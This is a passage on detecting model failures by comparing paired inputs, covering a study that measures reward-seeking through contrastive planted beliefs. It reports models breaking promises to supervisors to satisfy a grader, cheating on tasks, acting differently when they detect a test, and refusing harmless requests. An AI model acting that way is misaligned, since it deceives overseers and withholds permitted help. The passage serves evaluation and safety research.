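A model can also make the opposite error to erroneous agreement, treating two inputs differently when it should treat them alike, as Jacobsen and colleagues described for image classifiers. The table groups several worrying behaviours by the pair of inputs that would reveal them.

| Behaviour | Inputs to compare | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instruction | an instruction and its reversal | treated alike, should differ |
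| Needless refusal | a harmless request and a harmful one that resembles it | treated alike, should differ |
| Needless refusal | a harmless request and a plainer wording of it | treated differently, should be alike |
| Acting differently when tested | the same task with and without signs of a test | treated differently, should be alike |
| Seeking reward | the same task with different beliefs about what earns reward | treated differently, should be alike |

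A search for similar embeddings can find candidates only for the first two rows. For misread instructions, a clear example is the similarity gate that accepted "administer" in place of "withhold". For needless refusal, researchers have compared models on pairs written by people or language models. No published study appears to have used similarity to find such pairs, though it would be easy to try.

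For the last three rows, the search covers the wrong inputs. A reversed search would look for inputs that a reference encoder rates as equivalent but that the model answers differently. That would probably catch the inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions about junctions. It would work less well for behaviour that changes during tests, because signs of a test are a real difference in the text, and a reference encoder can't determine that this difference shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. Someone would have to specify that beforehand, which requires already suspecting the problem.

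Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, which makes it harder to judge from an audit how the model would act in real use. No one seems to have demonstrated a similarity search finding this change in behaviour.

### A paired test for reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores each of the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model give the same answers to every prompt, so prompts and answers from ordinary training would not distinguish them.

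Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$ of computer code, such as a compact way of writing loops, while another authority $D$ (users, for instance) prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then get the same programming tasks, and the measure is

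$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where each rate is the share of answers with the feature. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

Reversing both preferences is essential, because if the documents said only that the grader likes compact loops, a helpful model might infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials with a single authority, and the measure couldn't show which authority a model was following.

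The test was applied to stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task later turns out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
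|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the company's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late model's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so it had already been acting much as if finishing the task was what mattered.

Similarity between inputs could not have revealed this, because both copies received the same prompts. The similarity was 1 in every comparison, and the copies differed only in what they had learned beforehand. Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may take them for a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), shows GPT-5.5 treating them as a test and writing the code that users would want.

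Two checks support the measure. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and the company's leadership, and on short programming tasks the gap always favoured the authority that the model was trained to please. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

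The results depend on how the model takes in the documents. Both sets of documents made the early model break promises less often, perhaps because all of them mentioned honesty. Some unnoticed difference between the documents could also favour one authority. The test covers mainly programming tasks, so a model might seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation.

Hidden states may offer another route. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. But the monitor's designers had to know in advance what they were looking for.
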